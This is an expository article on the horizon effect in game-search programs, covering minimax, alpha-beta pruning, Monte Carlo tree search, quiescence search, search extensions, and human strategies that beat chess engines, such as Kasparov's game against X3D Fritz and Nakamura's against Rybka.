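# The horizon effect and exploits that lie beyond a search's reach

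## How game programs look ahead, and what a search horizon is

The horizon effect is an error in programs that choose their moves by looking ahead. Such a program searches only a limited number of moves deep, so consequences beyond that limit do not affect its choice. Hans Berliner, a chess programmer, named the effect in 1973. The name also covers cases in which a program detects a coming loss and makes bad moves that only delay it past the limit. Researchers have since studied related failures in the board game Go, where the superhuman program KataGo loses to a slowly built trap, and in language models, which generate text.

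David Eppstein gives an example in *Which nodes to search?* (1997), lecture notes for a game programming course at UC Irvine. A chess program looks seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Its knight is trapped in a corner, and an opponent who plays well will capture it within those seven moves. But if the program first gives up a pawn elsewhere, taking that pawn delays the opponent, and the knight's capture falls beyond the seventh move. Along that line, the search now finds only the loss of a pawn. A pawn is worth less than a knight, so the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the knight is still trapped, and the program gives up another pawn for the same reason.

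Chess players usually count a knight as worth three pawns. If a program gives up a pawn on each of four turns to delay losing a knight, it loses more than the knight was worth, and the opponent takes the knight anyway. At each turn the program was right that losing a pawn is better than losing a knight, but it wrongly treated the knight as safe once the capture was too many moves ahead for its search to reach.

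### Game trees, minimax and the evaluation function

Programmers represent the possible futures of a game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each new position branches again. One move by one player is a ply, so a move and its reply make two plies. The positions where the program stops searching are the leaves of the tree.

In a very small game, a program could follow every branch to the end and use the rules to determine the result. Chess and Go are far too big for this, so the program stops early and estimates the result with an evaluation function, a rule or neural network that scores a position without looking any further ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation function in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading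 chess program, as a weighted sum of handwritten features, including the pieces on the board, their mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish has since moved to a neural network. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the use of separate search and evaluation functions to the start of computer chess, in a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

The minimax procedure uses the scores of the leaves to choose a move. It assumes that the program picks whatever gives the highest score and that the opponent picks whatever gives the lowest. Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions that score 3 and 6. The opponent would choose the 3, so A is worth 3. The opponent's best reply to B leads to a score of 2, so B is worth 2 and the program plays A. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this step at every level,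 from the leaves back to the root.

The search horizon is the point at which a search stops looking ahead and relies on its evaluation function. The horizon would do no harm if the evaluation function were perfect, because a program could look one ply ahead and choose the move with the best score. Real evaluation functions are most likely to be wrong when the position is about to change sharply. For example, a simple count of pieces gives full value to a knight that the opponent will capture on the next move.

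The horizon also moves forward as the game proceeds. A seven-ply search misses a loss nine plies away, but after each side makes one move, the loss is seven plies away and the search finds it. This late discovery does little harm if the program can still escape. The program loses when its last chance to escape passes before the loss comes within the search's range. To beat a program this way, an opponent must therefore make the distance from that last chance to the loss longer than the program's search.

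### What two more plies cost

If every position offers b moves, a search that looks d plies ahead must account for b^d lines of play. A chess position offers about 35 moves on average, so looking six plies ahead involves 35^6 lines, or about 1.8 billion.

Programs can examine far fewer positions by using alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. In the small tree above, the program has already established that A is worth 3. It then finds that the first reply to B leads to a score of 2. It can stop there, because the opponent will never allow more than 2 after B, whatever the other reply leads to, and A is already better. The program leaves one leaf unexamined and still gets the same answer as full minimax.

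How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine all four leaves. Trying the best move first at every position cuts the number of leaves from b^d to about b^(d/2), as Plaat shows, and with the worst order alpha-beta saves nothing. Plaat reports that typical high-performance programs try the best move first in more than 90 per cent of positions. They manage this partly by running a quick shallow search and using its results to sort the moves for the deeper one.

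The table applies these formulas to b = 35. The ideal case uses the exact count Plaat gives, which is 2·b^(d/2) − 1 for an even number of plies.

| Plies ahead | Lines without pruning | Lines with ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | about 86,000 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | about 3 million |

Searching two more plies multiplies the work by 35 × 35 = 1,225 without pruning, and by 35 with ideal pruning. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second in their tests. At that speed, an unpruned search would take about 26 seconds for six plies and nearly nine hours for eight.

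An attacker can push a capture beyond a program's search horizon by giving a check first. Suppose an attack wins a piece on the sixth ply, just within reach of a six-ply search. If the attacker first gives a check, which the opponent has to answer, the same capture comes on the eighth ply. The attacker may lose nothing by giving the check, but the defending program needs at least 35 times as much computation to reach the capture with a uniform search, because it can't tell beforehand which line holds the danger and must look two plies further along all of them.

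That is the worst case, though, and working chess programs do not search every line to the same depth. Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, searches further along lines with checks and lines where a player has only one sensible move. A check with a single legal reply adds hardly any branches, so following that line for two more plies takes little computation. The attacker therefore does better with moves that force a reply but that the program's rules do not classify as forcing. Stockfish also searches less deeply along moves that its heuristics rate as unpromising. Its horizon is therefore closer on some lines than on others, and a quiet but deadly move may be on a line where the horizon is close.

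### The rules of Go that matter here

Several of the best-studied failures come from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. The player who occupies and surrounds more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a small compensation for moving second.

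An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. An opponent's stone there would have no liberties, so the opponent can play it only if it takes the group's last liberty and captures the group. A group with one eye can be captured once the opponent has filled all its other liberties. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured, because the opponent can't fill either eye while the other is open.

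Because of these rules, slow losses are common in Go. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead long before the opponent captures it. If the group has ten liberties and gains no more, the opponent needs ten moves to capture it, and if the defender moves after each of the first nine, the capture takes 19 plies. Go also offers many more moves per turn than chess. An empty board has 361 points, so the first two plies allow 129,960 sequences of stones, compared with about 1,225 two-ply sequences in a typical chess position. Even with pruning, a full search to 19 plies is infeasible.

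### Monte Carlo tree search

From 2006 on, Go programs used a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. Plaat, who had worked on minimax programs, describes it as a shock to researchers who had been taught to make sure a search tries every move, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. The new method skipped moves by design, and it worked much better in Go.

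Current programs combine search with two neural networks. The policy network proposes moves by giving each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero merges the two networks into one with two outputs. Training pushes the policy output towards the moves that the search preferred, and the value output towards the actual winner of each game.

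One pass of the search down the tree is a visit (papers also say "simulation" or "playout"). Each visit goes through the same steps:

1. The search starts at the current position and picks a move by the selection rule below. It does the same at the next position, and the next, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree. The network evaluates it once and returns a value for the position and a probability for every legal move there.
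3. The search goes back up the path it took. For every move on the path it raises the visit count by one and updates the move's average value with the new result.

After a fixed number of visits the program stops and, when it plays at full strength, makes the move with the most visits.

The selection rule picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value, for the player whose turn it is, of the positions the search has evaluated below this move. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N is the total number of visits so far to all moves from this position, and n is the number to this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses c = 1.1 for KataGo, the open-source program he wrote.

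At first the second term dominates, and the search follows the policy network. As a move collects visits, 1 + n grows and the term shrinks, so in the long run the choice depends mainly on Q. If the search stops visiting a move, that move's score slowly rises, because √N keeps growing while the move's own n stays the same.

Wu's constants can be used to estimate how many visits a position needs before the search tries an unlikely move. An untried move in KataGo has no average yet, so the program gives it a provisional Q, up to 0.2 below the value of the position it starts from. Suppose one move has taken all the visits so far and its Q equals that value. Another move with a P of 1 per cent then gets its first visit after about 500 visits to the position, and one with a P of 0.1 per cent after about 35,000. If the first evaluation of the 0.1 per cent move is also 0.2 below the leading move's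 Q, its second visit comes after about 136,000. Wu found a similar problem in training, where KataGo adds random noise to P so that it tries unexpected moves. In informal tests, a good move could still go undiscovered because its first evaluation was poor and the search did not return to it. He changed the training search to give any move it had tried once a minimum number of visits.

Because Q is an average, it responds slowly when the search finds a refutation. Suppose a move has 900 visits and an average winning chance of 0.8 when the search discovers a reply that refutes it completely. Even if every later visit goes to that reply and returns 0, Q takes another 900 visits to fall to 0.4. Minimax would have dropped the move's score to 0 at once. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in averaging, because a neural network makes scattered errors that tend to cancel out over a large part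 of the tree, while minimax carries the biggest error to the root. Their program AlphaZero, which searches this way, examined 80 thousand chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and lost none of their 100 games. I think both points hold, because averaging dampens any outlying score, whether it is a stray error or the one correct score among many wrong ones.

Looking ahead this way makes a program much stronger. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network play without search, always choosing the move with the highest probability P, and measured an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, the same program reached 5,185. A 200-point gap on the Elo scale means the stronger side wins about three games in four.

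A visit count gives the size of a search tree but not its depth. Each visit adds one position to the tree, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), so 1,600 visits produce a tree of about 1,600 positions. If all the visits ran down a single line, the tree would be 1,600 plies deep. If they spread evenly over an empty Go board, they would cover the 361 first moves and about 1 per cent of the replies. Real searches fall in between, with a few long lines and many short ones. Ten times as many visits may therefore lengthen the main line by a few plies, or widen the tree around it, without searching the decisive line any deeper.

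### Three ways to miss a loss

A program may play a move that leads to a loss because of a failure in depth, selection or evaluation. The stuck knight is a failure of depth. The search follows the right line but stops before the loss, and searching a few more plies would change the program's choice.

In a failure of selection, the loss is close enough for the search to reach, but the search never tries the line that leads to it, or tries it once and drops it. Full minimax avoids this failure because it examines every move up to its horizon. According to UC Irvine's notes, a program that discards "obviously bad" moves can search much deeper, but some of those moves are brilliant sacrifices, and the program will fall into the trap when its opponent plays one. In Monte Carlo tree search, the policy network discards moves by giving them a low P.

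In an evaluation failure, by contrast, the search reaches the decisive position, but the evaluation function scores it as safe. For example, a value network might give a high chance of winning to a player whose largest group is already dead.

To tell whether a loss came from depth, selection or evaluation, an investigator can go back to the last position where the program could still have saved itself. If a somewhat longer search finds the saving move, depth is the likely cause. In Monte Carlo tree search, however, extra visits also widen the tree, so it helps to check where the visits went. If the decisive reply received almost no visits, that suggests a selection problem. The investigator can also play out the losing line and record the value network's score at each step, without any search. If the score stays high after the loss has become unavoidable, that suggests an evaluation problem.

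The causes overlap. A better evaluation can make up for a lack of depth. Stockfish's 2016 evaluation function had a feature for trapped pieces, and a function like that might have scored the stuck knight lower without the program searching a single extra ply. In Monte Carlo tree search, an evaluation error can also make the search too shallow. A wrong score for the opponent's best reply lowers its Q, so the search visits that reply less and doesn't look far beyond it. The evaluation error then looks like one of selection or depth to anyone who only counts visits.

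The distinction matters most for whether more search would help. More search helps with a failure of depth, but how much is needed depends on the game's branching factor. It helps with a failure of selection once the visit count N is large enough for √N to make up for a small prior P. When the evaluation itself is wrong, most of the extra visits only add more positions with the same wrong score. The search then has to reach positions that the network scores correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules decide the result.

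## The delaying sacrifice in chess and the repairs made for it

Programmers saw chess programs throw away material long before anyone explained why. One team complained of an "Ostrich Effect" at a conference panel in 1971, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* page. The lasting explanation came from Berliner (1973), whose *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* traced the errors to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search.

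The simplest case in Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), needs only a one-ply search. White is a rook behind, and White's queen can take a rook that Black defends. The capture levels the material, so the program makes it, and Black takes the queen. The error comes from stopping halfway through an exchange and counting the pieces there. Berliner writes that nothing exists for the program unless the evaluation function can detect it when the search ends. A program that compares thousands of lines will therefore favour those that happen to end when its position looks better than it is.

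### The bishop on a4

Berliner's main example already includes a partial fix for this problem. The program searches three plies, then follows any captures until none is worth making, a method called quiescence search that is described below. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of Friedel's 1983 German magazine article, gives the moves in modern notation. A letter from a to h names the file, starting from White's left, and a number from 1 to 8 names the rank, starting from White's side. Players usually value a queen at 9 points, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3 and a pawn at 1.

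A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. A human player can see that the bishop is lost, because its only retreat is to b3, where Black can attack it again by moving a pawn from c5 to c4.

The program first tries retreating the bishop to b3. Black's pawn advances to c4, White makes some third move, and the regular search ends. The capture search then finds that the pawn can take the bishop, so the program scores the line as a lost bishop and looks for a better move.

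The program finds a pawn push to e5, which attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the trade is even. Black does better to take the pawn on e5. White then retreats the bishop to b3 on the third ply, where the regular search ends. Black can now win the bishop by moving a pawn from c5 to c4, but the capture search never tries this move because it is not a capture. The program scores the line as the loss of one pawn and plays it.

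On the next turn, White still cannot save the bishop. White's rook can take a bishop on d7, a knight takes the rook, and White's bishop again reaches b3 on the third ply. Trading a rook for a bishop loses 2 points, less than the 3 points the bishop is worth, so the program makes that trade too. It has now lost 3 points in all, the full value of the bishop, and Black still wins the bishop. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

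The capture search did not prevent this. Berliner describes such a program as searching under two sets of rules, with every move allowed in the regular search but very few in the capture search. The pawn sacrifice moves the danger out of the regular search, which would try c5 to c4, and into the capture search, which can't.

The same thing happens with larger pieces. Suppose White searches four plies, and Black can trap White's queen with a quiet move and take it on the next turn. White can interrupt this by offering a rook that Black must take to stop a threat.

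| Ply | White accepts the loss | White gives up the rook first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White makes any move | White offers the rook |
| 2 | Black's quiet move traps the queen | Black takes the rook |
| 3 | White makes any move | White makes any move |
| 4 | Black takes the queen | Black's quiet move traps the queen |
| Score when the search stops | −9 | −5 |
| Score after six plies | −9 | −14 |

The program compares −9 with −5 and gives up the rook. On its next turn, the rook is gone whichever move the program chooses, so that loss no longer affects the choice. If the other rook can make a similar threat, the program again compares losing 9 with losing 5, gives up that rook too, and ends up 19 points down after also losing the 9 it was trying to save.

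### Gains taken too early

Berliner called useless delay the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain because it lies within its search depth, although waiting would bring a larger one.

In one of his positions, White has a pawn two steps from becoming a queen, and the program searches three plies. If the pawn advances, Black's knight has to take it, and White's knight recaptures. White gains 2 points by trading a pawn for a knight, but then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously hard. The better plan is to bring White's bishop to a new square in two quiet moves, after which Black can neither stop the pawn nor give up the knight for it. Turning the pawn into a queen gains 8 points. The quiet plan wins nothing within three plies, however, so the program takes the 2 points.

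In another position the program, playing White, tries to post a knight on a strong central square, but Black can always drive it away with a pawn. With a five-ply search, the program chooses a line in which White exchanges pawns, then rooks, and moves the knight to the square on the fifth ply. The pawn move that would dislodge it comes on the next ply, which the search doesn't reach. White gains nothing from the knight move and can't undo the pawn exchange.

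The two cases need different fixes. A slightly longer search would have found the pawn move that drives the knight away. The program wasted the promotion because it didn't know that an unstoppable pawn will still be there next turn. Berliner doesn't blame the search for that mistake, and he says that even a five-ply search could not be expected to find the right plan.

### An endgame that sets the trap on purpose

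Friedel exploited the effect against the commercial chess computers of 1983. In his test position, White has a king on g2 and a bishop. Black has a knight stuck in the corner on h1, and pawns that will win the game once Black's king supports them. Taking the knight at once loses for White, because Black's king then goes to e5 and d4 to support the pawns. Against the CC Sensory 9 on its third level, Friedel instead moved his king away from the knight, to f3.

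From f3, White's king still guards both squares to which Black's knight could jump. Black's winning reply is to move the king to e5. White's king then returns to g2 on the second ply and takes the knight on the fourth, so a search of about four plies finds the loss of the knight. The computer instead gave up a pawn by pushing it to c4. White's bishop uses a move to take the pawn, which delays the capture of the knight to the sixth ply.

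Friedel's bishop took the pawn, and Black's king went to e5. If the bishop had then returned to g2, the computer would have attacked it with the king to save the knight, and that move also happened to win. So Friedel moved the bishop back to g8, out of the king's reach. The computer again found that it was about to lose the knight and gave up another pawn to delay the loss. With both pawns gone, White takes the knight and draws.

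If the king had stayed on g2, the computer would have seen that it could not push the loss of the knight beyond its search depth, and it would have given up the knight and won. With the king too far away, the search would have found no threat, and the computer could have played the winning king move. The trick works only if the loss lies inside the search but close to its edge, so Friedel needed a fair idea of how far the machine looked ahead. The trick also relied on a poor evaluation function. Black did not need the knight to win, and the computer would have let it go if the function had valued the advancing pawns correctly.

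### Quiescence search

The principle behind quiescence search is older than any working chess program. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces it to papers by Claude Shannon and Alan Turing in the early 1950s, which held that a program should evaluate only positions where nothing violent is about to happen. Once the regular search has used up its plies, a basic quiescence search works like this:

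1. The program scores the position with its evaluation function. The player to move doesn't have to capture anything, so this score is a minimum for that player. Programmers call accepting it "standing pat".
2. If the minimum already allows alpha-beta pruning to discard the line, the program stops.
3. Otherwise it tries each capture and repeats the procedure for the other player in the position that results.
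4. It returns the best score it has found, whether from standing pat or from a capture.

This prevents the one-ply blunder with the queen. White is a rook behind and can stand pat at −5. Taking the rook brings the material count to 0, but the search continues, Black takes the queen, and the count falls to −9. Standing pat is better for White, so the search no longer favors the capture.

The procedure always ends, because every capture removes a piece from the board. But it can add a small tree to each leaf of the regular search, so programmers limit the kinds of move it considers. Marsland lists programs that follow only a single exchange, and others that include every capture and every reply to check. He writes that they would ideally add some checks and the advance of pawns close to promotion, but many programs examined those only in simple endgames. He found these searches poor at handling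 threats of checkmate and forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Moves that fork pieces or prepare mate often capture nothing.

In the table above, the search after the rook sacrifice stops with White to move and White's queen trapped. White stands pat, and the score stays at −5. Some programs forbid standing pat when the opponent has a big threat at the last ply, and make the player try an actual move to escape. With this rule, the search would find the −14. The rule would not save the bishop on a4, because when that search stops, Black still needs one more quiet move to threaten the bishop on b3.

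Quiescence search could admit quiet moves as well, but programmers hesitated to allow this. Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, explained why in a reply to McCracken (1995) in the newsgroup thread *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?*. The best defence to a tactical threat is often a quiet move, so a program that admits quiet attacking moves must also search all the defender's replies, and the search tree grows enormously. He preferred a crude quiescence search that left as much of the work as possible to the regular search, which skips no moves.

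Berliner drew the opposite conclusion and wanted one set of rules for the whole search, with no fixed depth. He built a program, CAPS-II, that ended each line when something in the position justified stopping. By considering only about two or three moves per position, CAPS-II regularly looked 10 plies ahead at a time when the best programs managed 5. It solved deep tactical puzzles that its rivals could not, but it played poor chess over a whole game. Berliner attributed this to tactical patterns he had not yet programmed and to the program's lack of positional knowledge.

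Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the leading program of the late 1960s, had found a repair that needed less computation. Whenever a line was about to become the program's first choice, the program extended it by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. In the bishop position, this extension finds the pawn move to c4. But Berliner pointed out that it catches only threats that take a single move to carry out, and misses a threat that needs two preparatory moves. He concluded that shifting the horizon was not enough.

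### Check extensions

Another kind of repair is to search deeper along the lines where delay is most likely. Checks and captures are the most common delaying moves, according to Hyatt's *What is horizon effect?* (2006). A program about to lose its queen can give check after check until the search reaches its depth limit, and score the queen as saved.

A check extension gives the search an extra ply whenever a player gives check, or in some programs whenever a player escapes from one. A check and its reply then push the loss only one ply closer to the edge of the search, instead of two. If a program added a ply for both moves, checks could not push the loss out of the search's reach, but the search might never finish, because a series of checks could go on forever without using up any depth. H. G. Muller, an engine programmer, describes a version of this problem in *Horizon detection*. His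 program wasted moves by placing pieces between its king and the attacker, which delayed a mate it could not prevent. It already extended checks, and when he considered extending these blocking moves too, the search exploded in size.

One extension takes little computation, but many can add up to a lot. *Is a Check Extension Really a Win?* warns that fruitless checks can greatly enlarge the search tree, and describes an engine that extends a check by only a fraction of a ply, or not at all if the check loses more than a pawn. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Check Extensions* page reports that other programmers also don't extend losing checks, or even search them less deeply. This saves time in most positions, but it also removes the extension for sacrifices that give check, which are exactly the moves a program uses to delay a loss.

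Captures that demand a recapture delay a loss as checks do, and many programs extended the search for those as well. They delay it less reliably, because an opponent who is about to win a queen can ignore the loss of a bishop but not a check. Neither extension helps with a quiet threat, which neither gives check nor takes a piece.

Stockfish's developers dropped check extensions in February 2024. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240209-1806* (2024) records the two test matches behind the decision. At a short time limit, the version without the extensions won 13,578 games and lost 13,371, with the rest of the 52,288 drawn. At a longer limit, it won 11,255 and lost 11,055 of 44,958. So the extensions no longer helped enough to justify the extra searching, at least in games between two versions of Stockfish.

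It is less clear whether check extensions had also stopped preventing blunders. In the forum thread *Why is Stockfish removing killer moves in move ordering ?* (shawn, 2024), engine programmers argued over the change. Martin Sedlak objected that his own engine solved tactical positions faster with check extensions, and that ratings are a poor measure of tactical blindness. Another participant answered that Stockfish aims to play the strongest chess, which need not mean being the least blind. I think both are right, but Sedlak's measure is the one that matters against an opponent looking for a trap. A weakness that loses one game in a thousand hardly affects a rating, but such an opponent can steer for it every time.

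### Singular extensions

Check extensions depend on a programmer's decision that checks are forcing. Singular extensions, which Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced in their program ChipTest, use search results to identify forcing positions. If one move is far better than every alternative, the player effectively has no choice, so the program searches that move more deeply.

The program can't tell in advance which positions are like this, so it has to test for them. Say the best move in a position scores 0. The program sets a threshold well below that, perhaps at −1, and searches all the other moves to a reduced depth to see whether any of them reaches it. If one does, the player has a choice, and the program doesn't extend the search. If none does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again more deeply. The only safe reply to a check will usually pass this test,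 as will a necessary recapture or a move to the only square where a piece is safe. That last kind of move may be quiet, in which case neither a check extension nor a recapture extension would apply to it.

The idea of singular extensions grew out of a game at a 1986 computer tournament, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* page. Two programs, Bebe and Lachex, entered a long sequence in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither program's search showed which side would win until well into the sequence, when both showed that Bebe's position was lost.

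Anantharaman and colleagues wrote that the technique "adds little overhead" to the search. Ed Schröder, however, dropped it from his program Rebel because it slowed the program too much, as he reported in the newsgroup thread *Simple question. Did the idea go away over time*. According to the same thread, the checkers program Chinook also needed a version that required less computation. In 2009, Stockfish adopted a restricted form that tests only moves an earlier search has marked as good. Larry Kaufman, a chess engine developer, thought this was the main reason for the large jump in strength of that version of Stockfish.

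The test uses a shallower search to evaluate the alternatives, so it can detect a forced move only if the penalty for avoiding it falls within that shallower range. If a player must make one particular quiet move now to avoid a disaster 15 plies away, the reduced search may rate a dozen other moves just as highly. No move then appears singular, so the program searches no deeper than usual. Plans that unfold over dozens of moves are even further beyond its reach.

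### Whether deeper search ends the effect

After reading the chess programming literature of the 1970s, McCracken suggested that deeper searches had largely solved the problem. He found it hard to construct a meaningful position in which a search of 8 to 10 plies or more would go wrong. Each delay sacrifices material, he argued, so over a long enough search the delays lose more than the piece they are meant to save, and the program gives up that piece instead.

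Simple arithmetic supports his claim when the loss is near. Suppose the opponent can capture a trapped knight on the fourth ply, and each pawn sacrifice delays the capture by two plies. Two sacrifices hide the capture from a six-ply search. They lose 2 points and the knight is worth 3, so the program mistakenly sacrifices the pawns. Hiding the capture from a 12-ply search would take five sacrifices, which lose more than the knight is worth, so the program gives up the knight instead.

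Detecting the loss of a more valuable piece takes a longer search. Marsland shows a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop in the corner pins Black's queen to its king along the board's longest diagonal. Black can trade the queen for the bishop, a net loss of 6 points. But Black also has four pawns that can step onto the diagonal one after another, and White's bishop has to take each of them to renew the pin, which takes eight plies in all. An eight-ply search with a captures-only quiescence search ends with Black to move, four pawns down, and the queen still on the board. It scores this line as −4, which is better than the −6 for trading the queen immediately. Black then loses the queen as well and ends 10 points down, or perhaps more.

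The history mostly supports McCracken too. In 1973 Berliner argued that no program built like those of his day could be extended to play at master level, partly because of the horizon effect. Ten years later the program Belle earned a US master rating, largely through special hardware that let it search deeper. Hyatt recalls that the effect was very common when programs looked 4 or 5 plies ahead, and says it was still present in 2006 but far less obvious. Friedel gives another position in which the computers of 1983 gave up four pawns, and a certain win, to postpone losing a rook. When he republished his article in 2020, a modern engine running in a web browser won the position with a thousandth of a second per move.

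But the calculation with the knight assumed that the capture was only four plies away. If the opponent needs 12 plies to win the knight, a 12-ply search can hide the loss by sacrificing one pawn, then another on the next turn, as the seven-ply program did with its trapped knight. Friedel's king move to f3 exploited this weakness, and Berliner remarked that such examples are easy to construct for any search depth. Deep searches are safer in practice because few losses in chess are both that distant and unavoidable. A programming guide by Mediocre Chess makes a similar point about misjudged gains. The first move rarely forces an error 20 plies away, so the program usually has time to change its plan.

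McCracken also saw that some delays require no sacrifice. If Black needs a few quiet moves to prepare an attack, White can keep threatening a valuable black piece, forcing Black to move it each time. The attack then falls outside White's search, and White has given up no material that could count against the delay. His argument also doesn't cover the positive horizon effect, because a program that takes a small gain too early has given up nothing to get it.

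Sheppard answered McCracken that such errors do happen, especially against people strong enough to aim for them. He regarded a position's score as its true value plus some error, so a search for the highest score is as good at finding large errors as at finding good moves. If ten lines are truly level and the evaluation function overrates one of them by 2 points, the program will choose that one. Sheppard thought that searching deeper was still the only reliable remedy. Amir Ban, another chess programmer, disagreed in a 1998 exchange quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. He held that exposure to horizon effects usually limits a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper is a poor way to reduce that exposure.

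In theory, searching deeper can even make a program's answers worse. Günther Schrüfer studied trees whose leaves the program scores only as won or lost, some of them wrongly. If too many positions depend on a single good reply, then beyond a certain depth a longer minimax search gives worse answers than a shorter one. To avoid this, the share of such positions off the main line must be below one in B, where B is the number of moves available, or about one in 36 in a typical chess middlegame. The result suggests that extra plies help least where the outcome depends on one reply and the search treats that reply like any other. It doesn't show that real programs get worse with depth, because they use finer scores and extend forced lines.

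McCracken's worst case is of this kind. Black's attack would fail if White moved one particular piece back to defend at once. White's search finds that the same piece can instead chase a black piece and reach a square that the evaluation function scores highly, perhaps winning a pawn on the way. The chase uses up the remaining plies, so the search stops before the attack arrives and doesn't show that White has moved away the only piece that could have stopped it.

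## Slow plans against strong chess engines

By the early 2000s, chess programs, or engines, calculated checks and captures far more accurately than any human, so players trying to beat them avoided positions where calculation would decide the game. They locked the pawns together so that the pieces could hardly reach each other, then prepared an attack through a long series of quiet moves. A locked position has few captures or checks for quiescence search and check extensions to follow. Singular extensions rarely apply either, because many moves look about equally good when nothing is under attack.

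### Kasparov against X3D Fritz

Garry Kasparov, then the top-rated player in the world, used this method in November 2003 against X3D Fritz, a version of the commercial engine Fritz. He had lost game two of their four-game match after a blunder and could win the match only if he won game three.

By move 12 Kasparov's pawns stood on b6, c5, d4 and e3, blocking black pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4. Black's one active plan was to push the f-pawn to f5 and then f4, where it would attack the base of White's chain. Black had reasonable chances. The Washington Times (2003) compared the position with a human game in which Samuel Reshevsky had White in nearly the same position and lost. Kasparov considered the position unclear, according to David Levy's ChessBase article on the match.

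On move 16 Kasparov won a pawn on a5, and Mueller (2003), who annotated the game, was surprised that Fritz still did not report a big disadvantage. Fritz never moved its f-pawn. Mueller recommended the push several times and wondered whether the programmers had forbidden it because it weakens the king's cover. Fritz's queen went from d7 to e6, h6, g6, back to e6 and, on move 43, back to d7. Kasparov used the time to move his king to safety behind his pawns and advance his a-pawn to a6.

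ChessBase's match report records that Fritz's operators resigned on move 45, although the program's score put White only about a pawn and a half ahead. White was one pawn up, so the score added little to a piece count. In the report's sample finish, which lasts 16 plies, White's rooks break in along the a-file. The only captures are two even trades of rooks, after which Black can't stop the b-pawn from becoming a queen. A search to the end of this line would have found the same material balance as at the start, so it would still have needed an evaluation function that recognised the pawn as unstoppable.

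A deeper search might have helped Fritz near the end of the game, but its earlier mistake looks like an evaluation error. The f-pawn needed only two moves to reach f4, well within the engine's search depth, but Fritz's evaluation function evidently undervalued the resulting counterplay. Levy had expected the loss as early as Black's fifth move, and he advised programmers to choose openings that avoid blocked pawn centres.

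### Nakamura against Rybka

In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura went further and got Rybka, the top engine of the time, to destroy its own position. Copeland describes the three-minute game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns blocked the whole board, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rooks need open lines, so they were worth very little in this position, but by the usual piece values Rybka had gained about four points.

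Rybka could not break through. Under chess's fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move. When an engine's search reaches that limit, it scores every line of aimless piece moves as a draw, or 0. Suppose the engine evaluates its position as four points ahead and can reset the count by pushing a pawn that it will then lose. That line scores about 3, so the engine chooses it over the draw, even if the push opens the position for the opponent. Rybka made such a push, and Nakamura eventually broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens and checkmated Rybka after 271 moves.

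The forum thread *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress* describes a general problem in which engines under pressure from the fifty-move rule make pointless sacrifices in drawn positions and often end up in lost ones. The engine Joker tried to make progress with reversible moves first, and raised its bonus for pawn pushes only after 50 plies without a capture or pawn move.

Nakamura's win is weak evidence about how engines play with more time, because Rybka was very short of time when it missed a chance to hold the position. As Copeland remembers it, masters who played engines online also refined such strategies by trial and error against programs that repeated their mistakes. But Rybka had similar trouble outside blitz chess. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* reports a game in which Rybka started a pawn down, a classical handicap. The position closed early, and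 Milov calmly built up an attack while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay.

### A queen that cannot win

A fortress is a position in which one side has much more material but cannot make progress against correct defence. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) gives an example from an endgame manual by Mark Dvoretsky. If White's knight on a4 takes Black's queen on b6, a black pawn recaptures, leaving White with a queen against a bishop. White then tries to open the other side of the board with the h-pawn, but Black gives back a pawn and locks that side too. White's queen has no way in, and the game is a draw.

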